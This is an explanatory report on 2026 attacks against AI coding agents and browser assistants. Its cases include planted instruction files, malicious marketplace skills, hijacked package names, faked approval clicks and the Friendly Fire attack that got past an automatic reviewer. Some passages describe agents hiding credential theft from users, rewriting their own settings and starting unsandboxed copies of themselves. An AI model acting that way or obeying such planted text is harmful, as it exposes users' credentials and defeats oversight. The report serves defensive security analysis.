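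Antivirus scanners have similar trouble with these files. In *Beyond source code* (May 2026), Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra of Google described several that people had submitted to VirusTotal, Google's service for checking a file against many scanners. One was a task file in a supposed coding challenge, set up to download and run an attacker's code when a programmer opened the project. It arrived on March 19, and no scanner flagged it for several days. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, confirmed that it was malicious, and the code it fetched resembled campaigns that researchers often attribute to North Korea.

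Another was a skill file, which gives an agent instructions for a particular job. This one instructed the agent to send out API keys and login tokens as "maintenance" and not to mention it to the user. No scanner had flagged it nearly two months after its submission. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra explain that such files are often valid text or settings, so scanners that search for known patterns of malicious code find no match.

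They also found two settings files that redirected Claude Code's requests to outside companies' servers, the same change that Forever tested five months later. They list several warning signs about one server's operator, including that it accepted only cryptocurrency, but they don't show that either server was used to steal anything. A submission to VirusTotal proves that a file exists, but not that it has harmed anyone. Google also sells the AI tool that flagged these files when the scanners didn't. The task file is the strongest example because a human analyst checked it.

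### Whether there is anything to patch

Weizman and Samet write that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch". They compare an agent that follows its instruction file to a browser that displays a phishing page, since both are working as designed. This is right in a narrow sense, because neither company made a programming mistake that a patch could fix, and an agent that ignored every instruction file would be less useful.

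But their own article contains a good counterexample. A downloaded program could once run by itself, until operating system makers began to require the user's approval. Those systems were also working as designed, since an operating system is meant to run programs. Their makers changed the design because the web had become a source of hostile programs, and the makers of coding agents could change theirs to deal with hostile instructions.

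One possible change builds on that older protection. Windows and macOS already label files that a browser downloads. An agent could check for this label before loading an instruction file and, if it finds one, ignore the file or show it to the user. This would have covered the route that Forever demonstrated, but not a file written by a program already on the machine. Labels can also disappear when people unpack or copy files.

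Another option is to ask the user again when something in a trusted folder changes. Codex already does this for hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) explains that Codex records the exact definition of each hook and skips any new or altered one until the user has reviewed it. If Codex treated instruction files the same way, it would have asked the user to review a new AGENTS.md in Downloads, however often they had worked there before.

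The prompt would help only if the user then read thirteen kilobytes of dull guidelines to the end. Teams also edit their instruction files often, so programmers would soon approve changes out of habit. Datadog's researchers found other project settings, in both Codex and Claude Code, that ran code as soon as the user trusted a folder, with no hook to review. They conclude that people should treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. Datadog, too, is developing a product to detect these attacks.

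A simpler remedy would be for agents to refuse instruction files in shared locations such as Downloads. Very few people are likely to have a good reason to keep project instructions there, so the rule would cause little disruption. To be effective, it would also have to cover agents that start in a subfolder of Downloads, since Claude Code can currently pick up a file in Downloads that way. Of the remedies aimed at the file itself, this one looks the easiest to justify because it doesn't rely on a download label or the user's patience.

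None of this would protect a programmer who opens a hostile project outside the Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files, the setup guides that come with most software, led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. An agent can't simply refuse to read README files. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes an attack called Friendly Fire that also needed no configuration file.

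For that reason, the best places for a patch may be later in the attack. In both of Forever's tests the agent rewrote its own settings, and in the Codex test it also started a copy of itself without a sandbox. Ordinary code in the harness could forbid both actions, or require the user's approval each time, whatever text had persuaded the model. Some programmers want an agent to edit its own settings and would find these restrictions a nuisance, but the restrictions would have obstructed each attack at its most damaging step, including in the half of cases where Claude went along with the request.

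### How vendors handled a related flaw

Vendors have responded unevenly even to a plain bug. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) covers research by Manifold Security on Git, the program most programmers use to track changes to their code. A project's hidden Git folder can contain a setting that names a command for Git to run. Many coding agents call Git in the background to see what has changed, so a hostile folder could make Git run an attacker's command without involving the model. The command ran outside the sandbox and with no approval prompt, and in some agents it ran before the user had decided whether to trust the folder.

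The danger arises when someone receives a project as a complete set of files, for example in a zip archive. Using Git to copy a project from a server does not copy the hostile setting.

Manifold disclosed eight such flaws across seven agents. By its retest on September 1, 2026, the makers of Cursor and goose had shipped fixes, and OpenAI had fixed the same weakness in Codex. Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and xAI's Grok Build still ran the commands. In November 2025 Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git command before the user trusted a folder, but by June 2026 the old behaviour was back. Anthropic fixed it again, and Manifold then found a second route, through a code review feature, that was still open at the retest.

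Microsoft closed this hole in its code editor VS Code in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder, according to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), a post by a developer who uses the name paddo. By paddo's account, Anthropic instead removes dangerous Git settings at each place where Claude Code calls Git, so its developers could forget to remove one whenever they add a feature that uses Git. This appears to have happened with the review feature. paddo tested a newer version of Claude Code a few days later and found the original route closed.

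Some vendors also disagreed that these reports described security problems. xAI had closed an earlier report of the Grok Build flaw as "informative". Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a separate Manifold finding, which Cursor fixed within three days and then also labelled "informative". Cursor published no advisory, so customers on older versions had no notice that they needed to update.

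### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

OpenAI had considered a hostile AGENTS.md file before. In July 2025 the chip company NVIDIA reported that a malicious software package could write one during a build and so make Codex insert unwanted code without mentioning it in its summary. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that OpenAI concluded that August that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised package, and planned no changes. NVIDIA called this a fair assessment, because a package that can write the file is already running code on the machine.

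That reasoning doesn't apply to the Downloads folder. A web page that can only save a text file can't run code on the visitor's computer unless an agent does it on the page's behalf. If attackers use this route, the instruction file gives them a way to run code that they didn't already have.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly responded to Forever's research by November 2, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). VPNLab.io notes that both companies already advise people to start agents in a project's own folder. The advice is sensible, but Forever's telemetry suggests that many people don't follow it.

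In the meantime, users and their employers have to do most of the work. NVIDIA recommends limiting which configuration files an agent can write to and using endpoint security tools to protect them from tampering. KIberblick tells programmers to keep approval prompts and the sandbox switched on, and to check Downloads and the home folder for instruction files they didn't create. Anyone whose agent has followed a hostile file needs to delete the file, remove unfamiliar MCP servers and server addresses from the agent's settings, and replace its credentials. Deleting the file alone leaves the changed settings in place, and a stolen login token still works.

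## Malicious add-ons and packages that agents install

People sometimes install add-ons that look useful but contain hostile instructions or code, and coding agents install packages on their own when a task seems to need one. In early 2026, criminals filled a popular marketplace for agent add-ons with malware. That summer, researchers found coding agents inside large companies installing packages whose names the researchers had only just claimed.

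### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computer or a rented server and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can read mail, browse the web and use other services its owner connects. It was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and within about two months it had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes its creator, Peter Steinberger, warning that most non-technical people should not install it.

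Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which they can download from a marketplace called ClawHub. A skill is a set of written instructions for the agent, often with scripts. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, and his OpenClaw agent found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, ClawHavoc. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, so their share had fallen from about 12% to 8%.

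VentureBeat (2026) reported 824 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to ClawHavoc, but the 335 figure comes from the first audit. Koi writes that ClawHavoc had since spread to every existing category on the site, but gives no new figure for the campaign.

Other companies reported different totals. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender finding that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks carried malicious payloads. VPNCentral reports 1,184 malicious packages by February 5, all from 12 accounts, one of which published 677. A limit on how much a new account could publish would have been an easy obstacle to add. TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills* cites the security company Snyk's finding that 283 of 3,984 skills had critical flaws that exposed credentials, but a careless author can introduce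 such flaws without meaning any harm.

Most of the skills in Koi's first audit contained no obviously harmful code, according to Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace*. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers or updaters, and their professional-looking documentation told the user to install something else first. On a Mac, this was a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows, it came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. The attack exploited the user's trust as much as the model, since a person could follow the installation steps without the agent.

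A few skills contained the harmful code themselves. Koi found two with a backdoor hidden in a working search function, so the backdoor ran only when someone used the skill normally. A reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another skill, supposedly for weather reports, sent out the file where the agent kept its credentials.

Unit 42 explains that OpenClaw doesn't separate an installed skill's authority from the agent's, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to. MITRE (2026), a research non-profit that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, observes that such a skill doesn't need to break into the system because it can instruct the system to compromise itself. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, except that here the owner let the attacker's instructions in by installing the skill.

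It is much less clear how many people the campaign harmed. Koi counted skills, not infected machines, and download figures are a poor substitute because they can be manipulated. MITRE describes a demonstration in which a researcher exploited weaknesses in a programming interface to give a poisoned skill more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. A cautious user who chose the most popular skill could therefore have installed a malicious one.

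### What the exposure counts measure

Other widely quoted OpenClaw figures from those weeks are counts of running copies of the agent, which researchers call instances. Cruz, of the security company Bitsight, found more than 30,000 instances exposed to the internet between January 27 and February 8. His team scanned the whole internet daily on OpenClaw's default port and counted each distinct instance once. Fewer were online on any one day because owners were constantly starting and stopping their agents. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) gives a separate count of more than 21,000 as of January 31.

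"Exposed" here means that a stranger could reach the agent's control panel, though not necessarily get past the login. OpenClaw has required a password or token since it was last renamed, but Cruz found that it accepted a single letter as one. Older versions could run with no password, and people were still installing them. Some owners had also put a relay in front of the agent so they could reach it from anywhere, and the relay made every visitor look like someone sitting at the machine.

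The figure of 15,200 comes from another company, SecurityScorecard, and counts instances open to remote code execution, which would let an attacker run commands on the host machine. Heal Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports it alongside 42,900 internet addresses with exposed control panels. The ratio of the two is consistent with the 35.4% of deployments that SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* flags. VentureBeat mixes two companies' scans by presenting the 15,200 as part of Bitsight's 30,000.

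These totals also changed over time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports another snapshot of SecurityScorecard's data, in which 12,812 of 40,214 instances were exploitable. By February 12, SecurityScorecard's count of exposed instances had passed 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).

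OpenClaw had patched these flaws on January 29, and Techzine reports that most of the instances found were running older versions. The 15,200 figure therefore reflects missed updates more than successful break-ins. SecurityScorecard blames OpenClaw's default settings for the exposure, while Cruz describes owners working around one warning after another. Either explanation is a concern because people were installing the agent because it was easy.

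These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because the same server could appear in both companies' scans and also have a malicious skill installed, and each of the 824 skills could have thousands of users or none. The problems also need different remedies, because hiding the control panel from the internet doesn't protect its owner from malicious skills, and unpatched servers would remain vulnerable even if every malicious skill were deleted.

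### What a marketplace scan can check

Steinberger added a way for users to report suspicious skills on February 2 or 3, according to Secure Blink's *OpenClaw marketplace flooded with 341 malicious skills in major supply chain attack*. Later that month ClawHub began checking skills with Google's VirusTotal. If a skill isn't already in VirusTotal's database, ClawHub uploads the whole bundle to Code Insight, a tool that analyses what the contents would do. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub automatically approves a skill with a "benign" verdict, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It repeats the scan every day in case a clean skill has become malicious.

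A scanner can compare a file with known malware, and Code Insight can detect a script that downloads and runs another program, reads stored passwords or hides its contents. It also checks a skill's written instructions. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* lists as a warning sign any text that tells people to paste in a command or switch off security. ClawHavoc relied mainly on such text, so the new scan should catch many copies of that campaign.

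Instructions in ordinary language are harder for a scanner to judge when they contain no command. Suppose a skill for managing invoices tells the agent to send a copy of each one to a certain address. The same sentence could describe a backup or a theft, so the scanner would need to know who owns the address and whether the user agreed to the arrangement. OpenClaw admits in *VirusTotal partnership* that a skill which uses natural language to direct an agent to do harm "won't trigger a virus signature", and that a carefully written prompt injection won't appear in a threat database.

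A skill can also send the agent to a web page for further instructions. A daily scan of the bundle would miss any changes the attacker made to that page, because the link would stay the same. ClawHub approves "benign" skills automatically, so any malicious skill that the scanner wrongly rates "benign" goes straight to users.

OpenClaw also promised to publish a threat model and a security roadmap. Koi offered a skill called Clawdex that checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones, which can help with skills Koi has already identified. But when Koi updated its audit, the new malicious skills included fake security scanners, so an owner looking for protection on ClawHub also had to check that the scanner itself was genuine.

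### Package names that nobody owned

The ClawHub attacks relied on someone writing a malicious skill. A study of company websites, published in late August 2026, found that an agent can also install an attacker's code by following instructions written in good faith.

The study was about llms.txt, a text file that some websites publish for language models. According to Common Crawl, the file gives the model a short summary of the site and a list of its main pages, so the model doesn't have to work through pages designed for people. A software company's file may also lead to the command for installing its product.

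Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, summarises research by an Israeli startup that had not yet launched publicly. The researchers, including Alon Hertz, examined 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 llms.txt and longer llms-full.txt files. On 120 of the sites, one of these files pointed to at least one unregistered software package or domain name.

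A company's instructions can name an unregistered package for ordinary reasons. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* suggests that someone may have renamed or abandoned a package, made a copying error, or published documentation in which a language model had invented the name. In any of these cases, a stranger could now register the name and decide what an agent receives when it follows the instructions.

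Hertz's team registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that contacted the team's server when a machine ran them. The first signal came within an hour, from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed from other Fortune 500 companies and startups. Each package also recorded the chain of programs that had led to its installation. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent appeared in those chains. None of the three companies responded to requests for comment before publication.

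Hertz distinguishes this from prompt injection because the instruction can be harmless and come from a real company. It becomes dangerous later, when someone else claims the name it refers to. The attack is hard for newer defences to stop because a filter has no hostile sentence to detect, and even a model well trained to resist injected instructions has little reason to refuse if its user wants the company's software and the command comes from the company's own documentation. The researchers' clearest example, quoted in a comment below Schneier's post, was a file from the software company Clerk. It contained a command that looked exactly like something Clerk would publish, and its only problem was that nobody owned the name.

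The experiment shows that agents in large companies will install such packages, but it is weaker evidence about the role of llms.txt, because the chain of programs identifies the agent and not the document where it found the package's name. Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware* notes that developers copy documentation containing dead package names, so an agent could have found the same name elsewhere. Most llms.txt files are also rarely read. Search Engine Journal reports on a study in which only about 1,100 of some 38,000 domains with valid files received any requests for them, and coding agents made just 10% of those requests.

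Neither Schneier nor TechRadar gives the share of signals that came from agents rather than people, or the exact number of names the team registered, so it's hard to estimate how often this happens. But one installation inside a large company might be enough for an attacker.

Criminals appear to have begun writing for agents as well. A report on longform.social describes malicious packages whose documentation made unusually long claims about how well they worked. Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs concluded that these claims were probably aimed at coding agents that choose packages by themselves.

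### Why the download looks normal

Programmers get most of their packages from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A programmer's computer may contact a registry many times a day, so a company that develops software has to allow the traffic. The connection is encrypted, so a firewall can normally identify the registry's domain but not the package's name.

A web gateway that decrypts the traffic could read the package name, but a name registered that morning has no bad reputation, unlike the package in Forever's case. The registry's response is also genuine. It delivers the file that the name's current owner uploaded, and it cannot detect that the author of a website's documentation meant a different owner.

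Network controls have a better chance of stopping an attack once the package is running. In Hertz's test, the package contacted an unfamiliar server, which a strict list of allowed destinations would have blocked. Its signals still got out of several very large companies, although some of the machines that sent them may have been outside the office network. A real attacker could also have sent stolen data through a service the company trusted, as in EchoLeak.

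Endpoint monitoring can fill in some of the missing detail. Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, told VentureBeat that defenders should follow what agents do on a machine, by tracing which program started which, instead of trying to judge their intent. CrowdStrike sells software that does this, but such records are clearly informative, because Hertz's packages used the same kind to identify the agents. A company could see from them that Codex had installed a package nobody there had used before. They wouldn't show whether the package was bad, and installing packages is part of a coding agent's job.

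### Pins, private registries, signatures and delays

The usual defences against bad packages predate AI agents. They apply to the package rather than the text that led the agent to it, which helps when the text isn't deceptive. But each was designed for one kind of attack, and none covers both ClawHub and the unregistered names.

A team can pin a package by recording the exact version it uses, normally with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. The computer will then install only that file. Pinning helps when an attacker takes over a package that people already trust, as happened in early 2026 to Cline, a coding assistant. Willison describes how a prompt injection against the agent that sorted Cline's bug reports could expose the project's publishing secrets. An attacker then released a version under Cline's real name that installed OpenClaw on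 users' machines but did nothing worse. Anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received it.

Pinning a package doesn't check whether it was safe to install. If an agent had added one of Hertz's packages to a project, pinning would have kept it there. An agent with permission to edit the project can usually edit the pin too. Pins also hold back security fixes unless someone keeps updating them, and the thousands of unpatched OpenClaw instances suggest that people often don't.

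A private registry is a company's own collection of approved packages. If agents can install only from there, a package with a newly claimed name isn't available and the installation fails. The firewall also becomes more useful, because it can block the public registries on programmers' machines. This would have been the most dependable of these defences against Hertz's packages. But someone has to approve each addition, and programmers will complain about the wait. Many companies avoid the delay by having their registry automatically fetch missing packages from the public one, which would have let Hertz's packages in. The restriction also has to cover downloads from ordinary websites, since some of the files in the study pointed to unclaimed domains.

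A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The llms.txt format has no provision for signing. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) examined 110 web-hosting and infrastructure companies that publish the file and found none with a control that would detect a change to it. A signature might reveal that an intruder had edited the file, provided the agent checked. But it wouldn't have helped in Hertz's study, because the companies themselves had published the faulty names and the new owner of a name could validly sign a package.

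Signed skills would have a similar weakness on a marketplace that accepts almost anyone. A signature would connect a malicious skill to its publisher, but the publisher might be an eight-day-old GitHub account. Unmitigated Risk (2025) points out that a company that blocks a signing certificate may also disable software it needs, because one certificate can cover many different files. Some registries now add a signed record of how and where a package was built. The blog Security Horror calls this record useful but insufficient, and recommends comparing each release's dependencies and behaviour with the previous version's.

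The simplest measure is for a company to refuse any package version less than, say, a week old, which gives other people time to find the malware. Even a one-day delay would have prevented the signal that Hertz's team received within an hour. A week's hold on new skills might also have protected users from ClawHavoc. Secure Blink dates the campaign's first uploads to January 27 and the end of Koi's audit to February 1 or 2, so the first waves would still have been on hold when Koi had its list. ClawHub had a one-week rule, but it applied to the age of the publisher's account, not the skill.

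Waiting before installing a package works only if someone examines it in the meantime. The malicious skill file that Google's researchers described had evaded scanners for nearly two months. An attacker can also register a name that is no longer in use, upload something harmless and add the malware later, so the delay has to restart with every new version. Urgent security fixes need an exception, but if the agent can grant that exception itself, a convincing page of documentation may be enough to make it do so.

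## Approval checks that failed: Claude for Chrome and Friendly Fire

A hostile instruction usually does no harm until the user or, increasingly, another program allows the agent to act on it. In the summer of 2026, researchers got past both kinds of check. Manifold Security, the company behind the Git research, found that Anthropic's browser extension accepted clicks its user had never made. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, showed that coding agents with automatic approval would run a hostile program from the project they were checking for security flaws.

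### How an agent gets permission

The simplest check is an approval prompt before each significant action. Anthropic called permissions, including these prompts, the "first line of defense" against prompt injection when it introduced its Chrome extension as a pilot in August 2025.

When the user clicks the button for a preset task, the software gives the agent a prompt that the developer wrote in advance. One such task in the extension has Claude find promotional messages in the user's Gmail inbox and click their unsubscribe links. The user's click shows that they wanted the task done, though the agent may still ask for confirmation along the way.

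With automatic review, a program makes most of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such program, a language model classifier that checks riskier actions before they run. If it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the user. Codex has a similar setting, auto-review, for requests that would otherwise need a person's approval.

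### A click that nobody made

Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, can read pages, click links and fill in forms using the accounts its user is logged in to. In late April 2026 the security company LayerX found that it accepted instructions from any script running on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking where the script came from. Many browser extensions can add scripts to web pages, so another extension could tell Claude what to do. LayerX called the flaw ClaudeBleed and described it as a confused deputy problem.

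The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine preset tasks. This was an improvement because an attacker could no longer write the instructions. Three of the tasks were practice exercises for new users and three worked with DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc (with its comments) and calendar.

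Manifold researcher Ax Sharma then found that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person or a script had clicked the button to start a task, even though browsers label each click accordingly. Another extension with access to claude.ai could therefore fake the click and start any of the nine tasks.

By default, Claude showed an approval box before it read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10, or high severity. If the user had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and the rating rose to 9.6, or critical. The box ought to help, since it would appear when the user hadn't asked for anything, but the task came with the product, and someone who had run it before might well approve it anyway. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* repeats a warning from the security company Zenity that users of the extension may get used to granting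 permission without reading the details.

Manifold demonstrated the fake click, but The Hacker News does not describe any mail reaching an attacker. Some tasks could do damage even if no data leaves. One of the nine tasks modifies sales leads in Salesforce, according to TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'*. Hexnode, which sells device management software, found no public reports of real attacks as of July 16.

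The flaw was the same whichever Claude model the user had selected, so better training would not have helped. Monitoring could also miss such an attack, because browser activity and network connections can look normal while it happens, according to TechRadar. The extension was the best place to stop the attack, because the browser had already given it the one fact it needed to do so.

### Eight releases without a fix

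Manifold reported the fake click to Anthropic on May 21, together with a second weakness. Claude's side panel would start with its permission checks off if its internal address specified this. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and later closed them.

It closed the second as "informative" because only the extension could build that address, and it did so only for tasks the user had already agreed to run unattended. That was a fair description of the risk at the time, but the weakness was still worth fixing because a later bug that let something else set the address would have removed the approval box from Manifold's first attack. A red banner warned the user, but only after the unrestricted session had begun.

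Anthropic closed the fake-click report because an internal report on ClaudeBleed already covered the underlying problem, which the company said "remains open pending a complete fix". Yet it had marked that internal report as resolved before June 9. On July 7, Manifold examined version 1.0.80, the eighth release since its report, and found the relevant code unchanged. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed this. Sharma had proposed a one-line fix to reject clicks that the browser had labelled as artificial. As of July 14, Anthropic had released no patch and made no public response.

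The extension left beta on August 26. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes several improvements to the extension's defences but doesn't mention the fake click, so it is unclear whether that release still has the flaw. "Act without asking" is now called "Skip all approvals", and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warns that nothing checks Claude's actions automatically in that mode. The side panel now defaults to automatic approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

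Automatic approval closes some gaps in the browser, but it may not catch a Gmail task that another extension starts with a fake click. The classifier compares each action with the user's original request. In this case the task's prompt presumably looks like that request, so reading Gmail would match it.

### Approval buttons that an extension could press

The single line Sharma proposed would have stopped the fake click, but other routes to the assistant remained. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covered research by Forever Security, the company that found the hostile file in Downloads. One ordinary extension could take control of the agents in Claude in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge and Opera Neon. Each product accepted commands from one trusted web page, and extensions such as ad blockers routinely change web pages.

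In November, Forever described a case in which the approval prompt failed. Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. It also worked from an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai. In a test described in The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), a browser extension used that session to ask Claude to install a package. Claude hesitated over the unfamiliar package but went ahead after a reassuring message that appeared to come from the user. Claude also asked for approval, but the prompts appeared in the web page the extension controlled, so the extension approved them.

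Being careful would not have protected a user here, because nobody had to be at the screen. Weizman argues in *ThisBash Escape* that a logged-in web session is "not, by itself, evidence that the user authorized a command". The obvious fix is to show the prompt somewhere an extension cannot reach, such as the phone app. This is ordinary engineering, though it takes more work than changing one line of code.

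Forever had reported the flaw to Anthropic on May 14. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and closed it as a duplicate of an internal finding. In October it told the researchers that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, existing users could still use Dispatch "for now", according to its help page. Weizman says that two other Claude features allow the same attack, but he has not yet published a test of them. Forever knows of no real attacks through Dispatch.

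### Friendly Fire

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, groups Manifold's finding with three other attacks from July and attributes all four to one flaw. That is a reasonable warning for anyone connecting an agent to an inbox, but it obscures a difference between the Chrome extension and Friendly Fire that affects how to fix them. The Chrome extension didn't check a fact that was available to it, while the software in Friendly Fire checked but reached the wrong conclusion.

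Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute asked Claude Code and Codex to check somebody else's code for security problems, a use that both Anthropic and OpenAI advertise. The code was a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, to which they had added a few files. One was a hostile program disguised as part of a security checker, and the project's README file included a recommendation to run the checker. The agents read the recommendation, examined the files, judged them safe and ran the program without asking the user. An attacker could have used this to run anything that the user's account allowed.

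Neither agent had unusual settings, add-ons or extra tools. Claude Code was in auto mode and Codex in auto-review, which their makers recommend over switching approvals off. The attack didn't need an instruction file or the user's agreement to trust the folder.

| Product | Versions tested | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 |
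| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 |

Milanov and Khlaaf wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models. In some runs, Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files didn't belong to the original library, or Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code, but they still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the project contained any prompt injection, neither found it.

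The researchers say they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they don't give the number of trials or the success rate. The results show that the attack can work on all four models, but not how often it does. Even a low success rate would be worrying, because an attacker who got these files into a popular library would have many chances. Agents do catch some attempts of this kind. The maintainer of another library had planted a much cruder instruction telling agents to delete code, and Claude Code stopped it.

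The attack fell outside Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies for reporting security flaws. AI Now informed both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce it, but mentions no reply from either. The Hacker News points out that there is no patch to wait for and reports no real attacks.

### What the automatic reviewer could not see

Anthropic's description of auto mode suggests why the attack got through. The first layer, a probe, scans the files and web pages that Claude reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to take control of Claude. The second layer, the classifier, then checks the actions Claude proposes. A README file that recommends a security check looks ordinary, so the probe may have had nothing to flag.

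The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages so that hostile text can't influence it. This works well when the action itself is suspicious. If text on a web page gets Claude to try to send passwords to a stranger, the classifier can block the transfer without seeing the page.

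In Friendly Fire, the user had asked for security testing, and the agent proposed to run something that looked like a security test. The evidence that something was wrong was in the project's files, which the classifier doesn't receive. Milanov and Khlaaf didn't publish the classifier's reasoning, so this explanation for the failed check is an inference, but it fits Anthropic's account of earlier mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it.

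Under auto mode's default rules, the classifier should block code copied from outside repositories, but it also trusts the repository the user is working in. That trust is sensible when programmers work on their own code, but much less so when the repository itself is suspect. AI Now doesn't say which rule, if either, determined the outcome.

No single line of code would fix Friendly Fire. A browser can distinguish a genuine click from an artificial one, but a program's description can be false in endless ways, and the reviewer has to judge each one. Better models will probably catch more false descriptions, as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly did, but a reviewer that judges text and code will always make some mistakes. A developer could forbid the agent to run anything supplied by the project it is reviewing. That rule would stop Friendly Fire, but it would also prevent the agent from running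 the project's own tests, which a reviewer often needs to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. The remaining option is to run the program where it can do little harm, such as in a sandbox.

AI Now concludes that changes to the model cannot fix the problem. It advises organisations that run critical systems not to let any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. This advice is safe and follows from David C's argument about confusable deputies, but it would also rule out most of the security reviews for which companies now buy these agents.

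### How often people read the prompts

Evidence from 2026 suggests that putting a person back in charge, the natural response to Friendly Fire, would help less than it seems. However, most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which was arguing for automatic review.

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern harmless commands that users should approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading them. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work, so they do refuse some kinds of request. Some of those rejections must be about taste or design, not safety.

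Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, telling them it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

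The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than programmers at work. That could explain a low overall figure, but it doesn't so easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%. If answering prompts wears down attention, it would produce a fall like this.

Many programmers already avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. As of June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve certain commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. For these people, automatic review replaces very little human review.

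### The case for automatic review

Anthropic also ran the testers' dangerous commands through auto mode, which blocked 89% of them. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer. On this evidence, auto mode is much better at stopping dangerous commands than a person who has already answered fifty prompts.

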